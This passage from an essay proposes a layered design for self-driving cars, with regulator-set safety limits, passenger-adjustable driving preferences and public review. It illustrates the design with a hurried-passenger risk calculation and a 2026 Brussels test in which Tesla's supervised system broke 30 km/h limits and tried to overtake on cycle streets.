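These mechanisms can be combined by giving each kind of change to the people who bear its consequences:

| Layer | Contents | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limits | Risk to others, distance from cyclists, speed limits, stopping rules | Developer and regulator, after review |
| Adjustable weights | Pace, smoothness, lane changes, motion sickness | Passenger, within tested bounds |
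| Review | Changes to the limits and to the passenger's bounds | A public process that includes people outside the car |

The limits have to apply to what the car does, such as the risk it imposes or the gap it leaves. Alice's drives show why fixing a safety weight isn't enough. The planner discards options that break a limit and then uses the passenger's weights to rank the rest. If every option breaks a limit, the planner chooses the least bad one. The emergency controller must also respect the car's motion limits.

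A developer should be able to tighten a limit quickly when there is evidence of danger, but loosening one should take longer and require evidence from the new setting. Each limit should also have a fixed review date, so that it doesn't stay too strict or too lax merely because nobody raised the issue.

Under this arrangement, somebody still has to make the hard judgement of where to set the limits, and a limit on predicted risk protects a cyclist only if the predictions are good. Almost every setting for pace also has some effect outside the car. The design only caps that effect, so passengers can still impose slightly different risks on others.

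### A passenger in a hurry

Suppose a passenger is late for a train and the car is behind a cyclist. In the earlier example, with a collision penalty of 50 million seconds, the car overtook if the chance of a collision was below one in 2.9 million. If a hurried setting triples every penalty except the one for a collision, that threshold rises to one in 960,000, and the cyclist could face three times the risk because the passenger is in a hurry.

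In the layered design, the threshold of one in 2.9 million is a limit that the hurried setting can't change. The passenger can still accept firmer acceleration, more lane changes on an empty road and a higher chance of feeling sick. If the setting worked as well as Alice's, this would save about 45 seconds on a 10 km trip. That may not be enough to catch the train, so the car should show the expected arrival time.

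Limiting the risk of each manoeuvre does not limit the total risk of a trip. If a car set to hurry overtakes six cyclists instead of two, and each pass carries the highest permitted risk, the total risk to cyclists triples. The car therefore also needs a limit on total risk per kilometre or hour. The hurry setting should reset to its default when the trip ends, since the next trip may not be urgent.

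### A move to a new city

Driving in a new city tests whether a car can identify and obey the local speed limits. In 2026, the Belgian road-safety group Johanna.be tested Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving around Brussels, where many streets have a limit of 30 km/h. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested. According to *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026), the car averaged 44 km/h in 55 per cent of the zones, which gave it more than twice the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h. In 90 per cent of the zones, it displayed the wrong limit, sometimes moments after correctly identifying the sign.

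The group also tested the system on six cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists. It didn't show the right speed limit on any of them and repeatedly tried to overtake, and the supervising driver sometimes had to stop it. Elsewhere, it often gave way to cyclists on its own. This was a small test by a campaigning organisation, but it suggests that a car that generally drives considerately around cyclists can still lack a local rule about them.

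Neither a passenger setting nor a higher weight on obeying the law would fix this, because a car set to stay at or below the limit will still do 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone if its software has recorded the limit as 50. The developer has to correct how the car tracks the limit and add the rule for cycle streets, then test both on local roads before offering the service there.

In the layered design, the car would arrive in a new area with its general safety limits but not the local rules. Until the developer has added and tested those rules, the car should hand over to a human driver or stay out of the area. The regulator can then decide whether local conditions call for stricter limits, such as more room for cyclists on narrow streets. The passenger's weight on motion sickness can carry over, because their susceptibility to it doesn't change with location. Their pace setting should return to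 the default, since the developer tested its bounds on different roads.
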